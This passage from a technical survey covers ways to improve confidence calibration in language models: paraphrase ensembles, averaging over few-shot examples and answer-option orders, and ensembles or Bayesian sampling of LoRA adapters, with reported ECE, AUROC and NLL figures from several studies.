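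Yang and colleagues also explain mathematically why agreement can estimate confidence. Suppose only two answers are plausible, and g is the average gap between their logits. Each paraphrase shifts the gap by a random amount, which follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with scale s. The model gives the leading answer whenever the shifted gap is above zero, so the expected agreement is

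1 / (1 + e^(−g/s))

When s = 1, this is the model's own probability for the leading answer. When s is larger, it is the leading answer's probability after temperature scaling with a temperature of s. A gap of 3 gives 95% agreement if s = 1 and 82% if s = 2.

A preference-tuned model's own probability is already too high, so recovering it does not correct the overconfidence. To do that, the paraphrases have to disturb the answers more than s = 1 implies. Mild rewording may therefore leave most of the overconfidence, but stronger rewording is more likely to change the question's meaning.

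Repeated sampling also varies the answers, and paraphrasing helps most when sampling alone gives a poor uncertainty estimate. When Yang and colleagues resampled Mistral-7B's answers to the original ARC-Challenge questions, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.60. Restructuring the questions raised the AUROC to 0.82 and improved the Brier score from 0.511 to 0.485. For Llama 2 13B, resampling alone gave an AUROC of 0.75. Restructuring the questions did not improve the AUROC and worsened the Brier score from 0.679 to 0.725.

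### Keeping the original answer

A system can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping its answer to the original question and using the paraphrases only to judge that answer. *SPUQ* (2024), short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", introduced a method of this kind. For an original question x₀ with answer y₀, and paraphrases xᵢ with answers yᵢ, the confidence is

Σᵢ sim(x₀, xᵢ) × sim(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ sim(x₀, xᵢ)

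Here "sim" is a score for how similar two texts are in meaning. Paraphrases closer in meaning to the original question count for more. If three paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 produce the same answer, and a fourth with a similarity of 0.5 produces an unrelated answer, the confidence is 2.7/3.2, or 84%, instead of the 75% that equal weights would give.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested SPUQ on four recent chat models whose training goes beyond instruction tuning: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which is a reasoning model. They compared eleven methods on 500 questions from each of three open-ended question sets. SPUQ used the original question and four paraphrases, while nine of the other methods compared five sampled answers to the original question.

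SPUQ ranked sixth on average AUROC, at 0.776. The best method, SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether repeated samples contradict the answer, scored 0.783. SPUQ ranked fourth on ECE, at 0.145, and fifth on the Brier score. Many methods needed a fitted conversion from uncertainty scores to probabilities, so Wang and Zhang consider AUROC the fairer comparison. By AUROC, paraphrasing the question was no better overall than repeating it unchanged.

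How well the paraphrasing methods ranked depended on the model. Averaged over the three question sets, SPUQ had the highest AUROC of all eleven methods for GPT-5-mini, at 0.769. Inverse-Entropy, the only other method that used paraphrases, came second at 0.758. For Qwen3-4B, the same two methods came tenth and last. This would make sense if stronger models give the same answer when resampled, so that only changing the question reveals their uncertainty. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-5-mini made few mistakes. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it got only around 25 of 500 wrong.

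CoQA also shows that paraphrasing can harm calibration. GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.010 when it stated its confidence after reasoning, compared with 0.071 for SPUQ. A model that is right about 95% of the time has little overconfidence to remove, and a few answers that differ in wording can make the confidence estimate too low.

SteerConf, one of the strongest methods in the same benchmark, instead asks for an answer and a stated confidence under prompts that encourage different levels of caution. It multiplies the average confidence by the share of prompts that gave the most common answer, and by a factor that falls as the confidences spread out. For example, if three prompts give the same answer with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, the result is about 73%, below their average of 80% because the confidences differ.

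### Different questions about the same fact

A paraphrase can change a question so little that the model repeats its mistake. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) therefore asked two chat models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70b-Instruct, different questions that depend on the same fact. For example, to check a model's answer about Australia's capital, you could also ask which city a diplomat must visit to see the country's parliament.

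The DiverseAgentEntropy method runs five copies of the model, called agents. One gets the original question and the others get variants. Each agent answers its own question as well as the original one. In each round, an agent receives the question and answer of another agent that disagrees with it, then keeps or revises its own answer. The exchange stops when all the agents agree, when no answer has changed for two rounds, or at a fixed limit.

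An agent gets less weight the more often it changes its answer. If the exchange lasts R rounds and agent j changes its answer in rⱼ of them, its weight is proportional to R − rⱼ + 1. In a four-round exchange, the weight before normalization is 5 for an agent that never changes its answer and 2 for one that changes it three times. The uncertainty is the entropy of the weighted final answers, which is zero if all the answers agree.

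The method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than repeated sampling did. AUROC over all questions rose from 0.792 to 0.833 for Claude and from 0.694 to 0.713 for Llama. The paper calls this better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, and the paper doesn't report ECE.

A second test separates the effect of different questions from the effect of the exchange. Each method could decline to answer when its samples or agents disagreed too much, and the table gives its accuracy on the questions it answered.

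| Method | Claude, declined | Claude, accuracy | Llama, declined | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question five times | 12.9% | 82.3% | 3.5% | 79.4% |
| Five equivalent questions | 14.9% | 81.5% | 8.4% | 81.8% |
| Five different questions | 34.2% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 81.1% |
| Different questions with exchange | 21.6% | 88.3% | 8.4% | 84.1% |

For Claude, asking equivalent questions did slightly worse than repeating the same question, even though it led the model to decline more often. Different questions exposed more disagreement, but much of it concerned answers the model could get right. The exchange resolved some of that disagreement. On Llama, the full method declined as often as the one using equivalent questions and was 2.3 points more accurate.

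Feng and colleagues also found that, on questions where every agent eventually reached the correct answer, an average of 19% of the agents' answers were wrong before the exchange. They examined 45 such cases and linked 42% to large changes in wording, 22% to a wrong answer that was more popular in that context, and 20% to added context that pointed to another answer. An ensemble of prompts can correct errors like these because the model has the knowledge and answers correctly under some wordings.

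### Robot instructions

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) applied paraphrasing to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models were fine-tuned for groups of simulated tasks, so the results provide little evidence about preference tuning. But they show what happens when a system uses paraphrases only to estimate confidence.

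GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl". The robot always followed the original instruction, but before it moved, the researchers ran the model on each paraphrase, took the average probability of its chosen action tokens as a confidence score, and averaged the 20 scores. They compared this average with how often the robot completed the task in 500 trials.

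| Model and tasks | ECE, original instruction | ECE, 20 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

OpenVLA improved substantially, while the other three models barely changed. Brier scores improved less than ECE, with OpenVLA's score on spatial tasks falling from 0.150 to 0.145. OpenVLA's calibration error generally fell as the ensemble grew from 1 to 5, 10 and 20 paraphrases. The benefit persisted with two other rewriting prompts that limited how much GPT-4o-mini could change.

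This ensemble averages confidence scores, not the probabilities of one particular action, so disagreement about the action does not directly lower its confidence. The improvement must come from reducing random variation between wordings, or from the model being less confident under unfamiliar instructions. Disagreement about the action was common on the spatial tasks, where only 13% of paraphrases led OpenVLA to exactly the same first arm movement as the original instruction, although most of the differences were small. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of trials, so most of its ECE of 0.162 must have been underconfidence, which a method for reducing overconfidence cannot be expected to fix.

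### When paraphrasing fails

Some paraphrases change the question. Yang and colleagues' prompt for free rewriting included an example about George, who wants to warm his hands by rubbing them. The original asks which skin surface would produce the most heat, while the rewritten version asks how George can produce the most heat and which part of the skin would work best. The rewriting model also did not see the answer options, so it could not check that they still fitted the question. ECE and AUROC improved as the number of paraphrases grew, but accuracy fell slightly and the Brier score was best at about five paraphrases. The researchers suggest that some rewordings had completely destroyed the meaning.

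Automatic checks catch some of these errors. Feng and colleagues used another language model to check 500 generated questions for each of their two models, and it classified about 95% as still requiring the original fact. At that rate, if errors occur independently, an ensemble with four generated questions would contain at least one faulty question about 19% of the time. Ambiguous questions cause a related problem, because their paraphrases may reflect different readings. The resulting disagreement comes from the ambiguity rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

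Weights learned from labelled data can limit the harm from poor task instructions, but they can't be learned for a question paraphrase that the system has just written. SPUQ's similarity weights partly make up for this by reducing the influence of paraphrases that drift far from the original. However, dropping a single word, such as "not", can reverse a question's meaning while leaving it very similar to the original.

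The model makes other mistakes however the question is worded. Feng and colleagues tested 50 questions that the model definitely could not answer. The agents disagreed on 36% of them, ended with "I don't know" on 54%, and all agreed on a wrong answer on the remaining 10%, which the method treats as certain. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, had the highest ECE in the text-davinci-003 experiment even after paraphrasing and temperature scaling. This fits the idea that a model can repeat the falsehoods it has learned whichever prompt it is given.

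Calibration errors are also large in newer models. On HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining several facts, Wang and Zhang measured an ECE of 0.34 for SPUQ with Qwen3-4B and 0.17 with GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly, so most of its error must have been overconfidence, with answers that stayed similar across the paraphrases far more often than they were right.

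## Averaging over few-shot examples, their order and the order of answer options

Besides rewording a prompt, an ensemble can vary the few worked examples that many prompts include, each a sample input with its correct answer. It can use different examples or put them in a different order. In multiple-choice prompts, it can also change the letter assigned to each option. These changes don't alter the question's meaning, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of its answers is wrong.

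### Why the answer shifts

In-context learning means showing a model a task through examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model processes the examples and the question as one text. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-Context Learning* that this gives the user almost no control over how much each example influences the answer. An irrelevant example can sway the answer, and so can a set in which most examples have the same label. The order of the examples also matters, because some are closer to the question than others.

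Models can also favour a letter regardless of the option beside it. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two small chat models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders. They used a plain prompt without the chat template. The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger one on 55%.

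Each source of variation has its own procedure:

- To resample examples, draw several sets from a pool of labelled examples, build one prompt from each set, and average the answer probabilities.
- To permute examples, shuffle a single set several times. This needs no additional labelled data.
- To permute options, reorder them, run the model, and assign each letter's probability to the option that stood beside it. Only then average, because "A" refers to a different option in each run.

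Unlike paraphrasing, changing the few-shot examples, their order or the order of answer options doesn't require a model to rewrite the text. But reordering answer options breaks those that refer to others, such as "both A and B".

### Cancelling a preference for a letter

Four answer options have 24 possible orders, but running only the four cyclic shifts (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) is enough to put every option beside every letter once.

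An example with two options shows how averaging over both orders removes the bias. Suppose the first option's content gives it a logit advantage of d, and the letter A gives whichever option it labels an advantage of b. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the first option gets probability σ(d + b) when it is labelled A and σ(d − b) when it is labelled B. If d = 1 and b = 2, those probabilities are 95% and 27%, so the model picks A both times, with 95% and then 73% confidence. The first option's average probability is 61%. In this setup the average exceeds 50% exactly when d is positive, so the option with the better content always gets the higher average probability. The 61% is still lower than the σ(d) = 73% that the first option would get without letter bias. Averaging the logits instead would recover σ(d) exactly, because b and −b cancel.

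Khan and colleagues tested four cyclic shifts on their models, including versions they had damaged by storing the weights at lower precision. The flip rate is how often the prediction for a question changes when the list is reversed.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, full precision | 67.4% | 71.2% | 28% | 15% |
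| 0.6B, full precision | 49.4% | 54.8% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64% | 31% |
| 0.6B, 3-bit | 25.4% | 26.0% | 75% | 71% |

The 4-bit model had the most room to improve because it strongly favoured certain answer letters. Averaging also cut its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 68% to 57% while its accuracy rose by 13 points, so about half of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy.

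At full precision, the averages for the original and reversed lists disagreed on 15% to 19% of questions. They should nearly always agree if the letter were the only source of bias. One possible reason for the disagreement is that cyclic shifts mostly keep the same options next to each other, so they cannot cancel an effect of one option on its neighbour.

### Splitting a long list of options

Long lists cause a further problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ensemble*, found that Llama 3 8B answered 91.9% of the questions in QASC, a set of science questions, correctly when it had two options to choose from, but only 73.2% when it had eight. Their method divides the list:

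1. Split the options at random into smaller groups, such as two groups of four.
2. Ask the question once for each group and record the probability of each option.
3. Repeat with new random splits, average each option's probabilities, and choose the highest.

The experiments used 20 splits for QASC, 6 for TruthfulQA questions with six options, and 40 for biology questions with ten options. Judging by their names, the models are base versions, which have had no preference tuning.

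| Model | QASC | TruthfulQA | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% → 80.7% | 52.0% → 59.6% | 62.0% → 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% → 66.3% | 32.1% → 54.2% | 50.9% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% → 77.9% | 53.8% → 60.3% | 59.8% → 66.0% |

The random splits also shuffle the options, and the paper doesn't compare its method with plain reordering. Some of the gain may therefore come from cancelling out the model's bias towards certain answer letters rather than from the shorter lists.

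There is less evidence on calibration. Xu and colleagues report no ECE, but their plots of how often confidence exceeds each threshold show more confidence in right answers and less in wrong ones. The averages need not sum to one. In their example question about the capital of the United States, the two splits shown give Washington an average of about 0.93 and the other three cities averages totalling 0.30. A user would have to rescale such scores before treating them as probabilities.

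Researchers with access to the model's internals can process all the groups in a single run. Xu and colleagues put the groups one after another in a long prompt, block each group from attending to the others, and renumber the positions so that each group appears to follow the question directly. Llama's accuracy on QASC fell to 19% when the groups could attend to each other.

### Resampling the examples

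Early work on combining example sets aimed to improve accuracy. Khalifa and colleagues, who did not measure calibration, divided six or ten examples into "buckets", ran GPT-J (a base model with 6 billion parameters) on each bucket, and combined the predictions. With six examples, their best version, which gave more weight to buckets that resembled the question, beat a single prompt containing all the examples by an average of 2.4 points over 12 tasks. Placing the examples most similar to the question last in a single prompt achieved half of that gain.

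*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of using a language model on seven classification tasks: with no examples, with three examples in the prompt, after fine-tuning on the task, and after fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples. The fine-tuning sets were small, with 50 examples for most tasks. The main model was Flan-T5-large, which has 783 million parameters and is instruction-tuned but not preference-tuned.

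The ensemble members differed in their examples, the wording of the instruction, or both. Li and colleagues combined them in three ways. "Mean" averages all members' probabilities. "Majority" picks the answer with the highest total probability, then averages only the members that chose it. "Max" takes the highest probability any member gives each option and rescales the results to sum to one. The table covers a hate speech task with three labels.

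| Learning method | What varies | ECE, single | ECE, mean | ECE, majority | ECE, max | F1, single | F1, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Wording | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.320 | 0.269 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Examples in prompt | Examples | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Examples in prompt | Both | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.160 | 40.1 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Wording | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.345 | 0.239 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
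| Fine-tuned with examples | Examples | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuned with examples | Both | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.246 | 0.115 | 58.7 | 60.1 |

Averaging over different examples barely changed ECE for the model that had not been fine-tuned. On Manifestos, a task of sorting sentences from party manifestos into eight topics, ECE fell only from 0.476 to 0.465. One would expect this if new examples rarely changed the answer. The majority rule did no better, because it discards members whose answers differ from the majority's.

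The max rule lowers confidence even when all members agree on the answer. If two members give an option 90% and 70%, and the alternative 10% and 30%, the highest values are 90% and 30%, which rescale to 75% and 25%, whereas the mean would be 80% and 20%. The rule therefore softens the probabilities much as temperature scaling does, and its success here depends on the model having been overconfident.

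Li and colleagues report that ensembling cut average ECE by 43%, but that figure is based on the best results among the variations and rules. Some of the values they report also cannot be standard ECE. On SST-2, a film review task with two labels, they report an ECE of 0.907 at 94.7% accuracy. Confidence in the likelier of two labels is at least 50%, so ECE at that accuracy could not exceed about 0.53. The overconfidence on Manifestos is easier to believe, because the NLL with examples in the prompt was 3.94, far worse than the 2.08 the model would have scored by giving all eight topics equal probability.

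Temperature scaling gave better calibration than ensembling when the labelled data were suitable. On the hate speech task with examples in the prompt, it reduced ECE to 0.068 in a single run, compared with 0.160 for the best ensemble. However, fitting the temperature on an unbalanced sample of Manifestos labels raised ECE to 0.933.

### Commercial chat models as judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports larger gains in a test on commercial chat models. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, and an instruction-tuned Mistral model. The models predicted which of two responses people would prefer. Each prediction averaged the probabilities from five prompts, and each prompt contained five example judgments meant to represent a different human annotator. An answer counted as right if it matched the human preference, so the results concern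 agreement with people, not factual accuracy.

| Model | Chat responses, ECE | Summaries, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 → 0.095 | 0.196 → 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 → 0.058 | 0.228 → 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.374 → 0.075 | 0.306 → 0.103 |

The content of the examples explains only a small part of this reduction. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell to 0.113 on chat responses and 0.079 on summaries. These drops are 85% and 75% of the full reduction, respectively.

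Averaging may not explain all of the rest, because the baseline prompt had no examples and the paper gives no ECE for a single prompt that has them. In a related test, the researchers let a chain of three models decline to judge when confidence was too low to guarantee 85% agreement with people. The chain could judge 60.9% of comparisons when each model had one prompt with examples, and 63.2% when each had five. That result concerns ranking more than calibration, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from the first prompt with examples.

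### Shuffling one set of examples

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) isolated the effect of example order in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They credit their permutation baseline to Jung and colleagues, but it averages over five shuffles of the same examples instead of five different sets. They tested it on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft chat model whose training included DPO, using eight tasks such as detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions.

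They compared it with a temperature fitted on the examples in the prompt. As the model processes the prompt, it gives probabilities for each example's answer based on the examples before it. The prompt already contains the correct answers, so the researchers can choose the temperature that minimizes NLL on them without collecting more labels. Their own method, CalibFormer, is a small network trained on other models and tasks to estimate from the same information whether the next answer will be right.

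The table gives averages over the eight tasks, with examples chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. The Brier score here sums over all the options.

| Method | ECE, random | Brier, random | ECE, similar | Brier, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.257 | 0.646 | 0.183 | 0.476 |
| Five shuffles | 0.214 | 0.612 | 0.141 | 0.439 |
| Temperature from examples | 0.091 | 0.575 | 0.084 | 0.437 |
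| CalibFormer | 0.072 | 0.560 | 0.061 | 0.422 |

Shuffling cut ECE by 17% with random examples and 23% with similar ones, while temperature scaling cut it by 65% and 54%. Most of this model's overconfidence therefore didn't depend on the order of the examples. Shuffling also raised accuracy by just under one point, which temperature scaling cannot do. With similar examples, shuffling matched temperature scaling on the Brier score despite a much worse ECE.

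### Missing knowledge

Order averaging helps when the model has relevant knowledge that the layout of the prompt obscures. In the shuffling experiment with random examples, ECE fell from 0.153 to 0.084 on a task of spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. On medical exam questions, ECE fell only from 0.218 to 0.212 and accuracy stayed at about 52%. The model's medical errors may have come from missing knowledge, which reordering examples cannot supply.

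The 3-bit model that Khan and colleagues tested is a more extreme case. Its weights were so damaged that it was guessing, and using four option orders raised its accuracy only to 26.0%, where chance is 25%.

An ensemble can still make a model less confident in answers it does not know. Without fine-tuning, varying both the examples and the wording and applying the max rule lowered the model's ECE on Manifestos from 0.476 to 0.193, but also lowered its F1 score from 13.0 to 11.2. Fine-tuning on 800 labelled sentences raised the F1 score to about 36, while none of Li and colleagues' prompt ensembles without fine-tuning scored above 15.3.

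## Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Someone with access to a model's weights can build an ensemble by fine-tuning the model several times. Full copies of a large model are too big for most people to store and load, so the ensemble members are usually low-rank adapters (LoRA) trained on one shared model. Nearly all the evidence comes from adapters trained on labelled questions, which become overconfident for a different reason than preference-tuned models do.

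### How adapters work and why they differ

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W\* of the original model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

W = W\* + αBA

If W\* is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8, and α is a fixed scaling constant. In the attention layers of Llama 2 7B, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many.

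Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so every adapter begins with exactly the predictions of the frozen model. For an input x, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for the two matrices are

for B: αg(Ax)ᵀ

for A: αBᵀgxᵀ

While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero. The first training step therefore changes only B, in a direction that depends on the random A. Two adapters with different starting values in A begin to diverge at that step, even when trained on the same examples.

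Adapters can also differ in the order of their training examples, the subset of the data they train on, or settings such as the learning rate or rank. Training on different subsets should produce more varied ensemble members, but each member learns from less data.

In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) compared random starting values with random data order. They trained groups of five adapters on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Either source was enough for a useful ensemble, but data order contributed more. A new random seed normally changes both, so in practice there is no reason to choose between them.

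### Five adapters on LLaMA-13b

Wang and colleagues introduced LoRA ensembles using LLaMA-13b, a base model with no instruction or preference tuning. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and loads onto a graphics processor in about six seconds, while one rank-8 adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in 0.1 seconds. Five full copies of the model would need 125 GB, but one copy with five adapters needs about 25.2 GB.

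Each adapter was trained on one of six multiple-choice question sets for 20 passes over the training data. For each question, the ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of the five adapters' probabilities for the option letters.

Before fine-tuning, with three worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-13b was fairly well calibrated on CommonsenseQA but often wrong. Fine-tuning with a single adapter made it more accurate but also much more confident in its mistakes. In the study's plots, ensembles of five adapters usually had higher accuracy and lower ECE than a single adapter. The gains continued up to 20 adapters, though each added adapter helped less than the one before.

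The study reports exact figures for both the five-adapter ensemble and an ensemble that retrained only the model's last layer. Judging by the NLL values, the five adapters seem to have had no extra regularization.

| Question set | Training examples | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layer | NLL, adapters | NLL, last layer | ECE, adapters | ECE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
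| OpenbookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 4.04 | 1.72 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The last-layer ensembles were often better calibrated, but they were too inaccurate to be a serious alternative. The adapters' ECE was highest on the sets with the least training data. On MMLU STEM, an ECE of 0.40 at 41% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 81%, if the adapter ensemble was overconfident at every confidence level. On the last three sets, its NLL was worse than the 1.39 it would get by giving all four options equal probability, even though its answers were much better than chance.

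Wang and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one adapter. Dropout switches off random parts of the adapter's input during training. They left dropout on after training, ran the model five times and averaged the slightly different predictions. This was only marginally better than using a single adapter normally, whereas averaging five separately trained adapters was much better.

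### Adding strong regularization

Averaging did not stop NLL from climbing as training went on, but weight decay did. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. With step size γ, normalized gradient g and decay strength λ, the update for B is

B ← (1 − γλ)B − γg

The usual weight decay λ of 0.01 has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues tried values from 100 to 1,000. At their step size of 0.00005, a λ of 1,000 removes 5% of B at every step. B stops growing when the decay term λB balances the gradient term g. The optimizer keeps the entries of g to roughly 1 or less, so the entries of B stay below about 0.001. The correction BA therefore stays small, and the model stays close to the better-calibrated one it started from.

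Applying the decay to B alone worked best. Applying it only to A left NLL high, and applying it to both matrices sharply reduced accuracy. Decay on B also tended to reduce accuracy somewhat, but ensembling partly made up for this. Combining decay on B with ensembling consistently gave the best NLL.

Other kinds of regularization combined less well with ensembling. One penalized each adapter when its predictions differed from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Another stopped training after one to three passes over the data. When applied strongly, both could eliminate the benefit of averaging because they kept every member close to the same starting model. Weight decay had this problem least. The researchers suggest that limiting the size of the weights still lets the members' predictions differ, especially over a long training run.

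The ensembles also improved NLL and ECE on subjects outside the adapters' training data. However, adapters trained on CommonsenseQA lost some of the model's ability to answer MMLU questions, and averaging did not restore it.

### Three adapters on Llama 2 7B

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, give exact figures for a single adapter and an ensemble of three. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, also a base model, on six sets of reasoning questions. In the same experiment, they tested their own method, Laplace-LoRA, which estimates uncertainty around a single trained adapter. The table covers five of the sets after 5,000 training steps. Winogrande asks which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

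| Question set | ECE, one | ECE, three | ECE, Laplace | NLL, one | NLL, three | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.021 | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.074 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.054 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

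On the sixth set, ARC-Challenge, an ensemble of three adapters cut ECE from 0.310 to 0.219. Across all six sets, the ensemble reduced ECE by 12% to 29% and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

On the small Winogrande set, much of the overconfidence remained because the adapters mostly agreed on their mistakes. One adapter was right 67.4% of the time, so its ECE implies an average confidence of 98.6%, again assuming that it was overconfident throughout. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the ensemble. When members are this sure of one of two options, each dissenting vote lowers the ensemble's confidence by nearly that member's full share of the average. The 5.9-point drop therefore means that only about 6% of the individual votes went against the ensemble's answer, although 32% of its answers were wrong.

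Overfitting can explain this agreement. The small Winogrande set has 640 training examples, so 5,000 steps with four examples each make 31 passes over them. Every adapter learns to answer the same examples with near-certainty and then remains that certain on new questions.

Yang and colleagues also averaged the three most recent checkpoints of one training run, which required no extra training. This beat the ensemble of three separately trained adapters on both ECE and NLL for four of the six datasets. On BoolQ, ECE fell to 0.012. Earlier checkpoints have had fewer passes over the data, so they may be less overconfident, even if they differ less from one another than separately trained adapters do.

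### Sampling adapters from one training run

Laplace-LoRA is one of several methods that replace repeated training with a probability distribution over adapters. In Bayesian terms, the training data D make some adapter weights Δ more plausible than others, and the posterior P(Δ | D) describes how plausible each one is. The ideal prediction averages over all of them. Since no one can compute that average exactly, these methods fit a simpler distribution, draw N samples from it and use

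p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, Δₙ)

This is the same linear pool as before, except that its members are samples instead of separately trained adapters. The methods differ in how they set the spread of the samples.

**Laplace-LoRA** leaves the trained adapter as it is and fits a Gaussian distribution centred on it. The covariance is

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights, and λ is the strength of a prior that favours small weights. If a small change to a weight would make the training answers much less likely, its variance is small. If the data barely constrain the weight, its variance is large. For 6 million adapter weights, F would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues approximated it one layer at a time. A version that ignored correlations between weights gave less consistent gains. They could choose λ using the training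 data alone, without a separate validation set.

At prediction time, the method approximates the logits as a linear function of the weights. The Gaussian over weights then becomes a Gaussian over logits, and the method samples logits without building new adapters. Suppose there are two options, and the gap between their logits has mean μ and standard deviation s. The average probability of the leading option is approximately

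σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

With μ = 3 and no spread, the probability is 95%. With s = 3, it falls to about 80%, the same as temperature scaling at 2.1. Laplace-LoRA therefore acts roughly like a separate temperature for each question, softening predictions more where the adapter's weights are less certain. Unlike averaging over a few trained adapters, it can lower confidence even when sampled members would rarely choose a different answer.

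**BLoB** (2024), short for "Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation", learns a mean and variance for each entry of A during training, while B remains an ordinary matrix. Each training step draws a random A from the distribution these define. The objective rewards correct answers under the sampled weights and penalizes distributions far from a standard Gaussian prior. After training, the user draws several versions of A, typically ten, and averages their predictions.

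**Training-free Bayesianization** starts from an already trained adapter. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) builds on BLoB's use of Gaussian noise in A, but chooses a single noise level for the whole model instead of learning a variance for each entry. The method rewrites B and A so that it can add noise of equal size in every direction the adapter can change. It then searches for the largest noise level that keeps NLL on a reference dataset within a small tolerance. The user samples noisy versions of A around the trained one.

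**SWAG-LoRA and IVON** both use training to estimate a Gaussian over the adapter's weights, then sample new adapters from it. SWAG-LoRA extends checkpoint averaging by recording the weights at intervals late in the run and fitting the Gaussian to them. IVON replaces the usual optimizer with one that keeps a mean and a variance for every weight and computes gradients at randomly perturbed weights, so the Gaussian is available when training ends.

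Sampling adapters mainly saves training time and storage. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, estimate that three separate adapters take three times as long to train as one, while BLoB and Laplace-LoRA each add about 11% to the training time of one. Methods that sample whole adapters must still run the model once per sample at prediction time.

### Trained and sampled ensembles side by side

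*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tests ten-adapter ensembles and several sampling methods on the Qwen3 family, using ten samples for each. The benchmark omits SWAG-LoRA and IVON but includes ScalaBL, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. ScalaBL works like BLoB but samples only r numbers between B and A, so a rank-8 adapter needs eight variances per layer, where BLoB would need tens of thousands.

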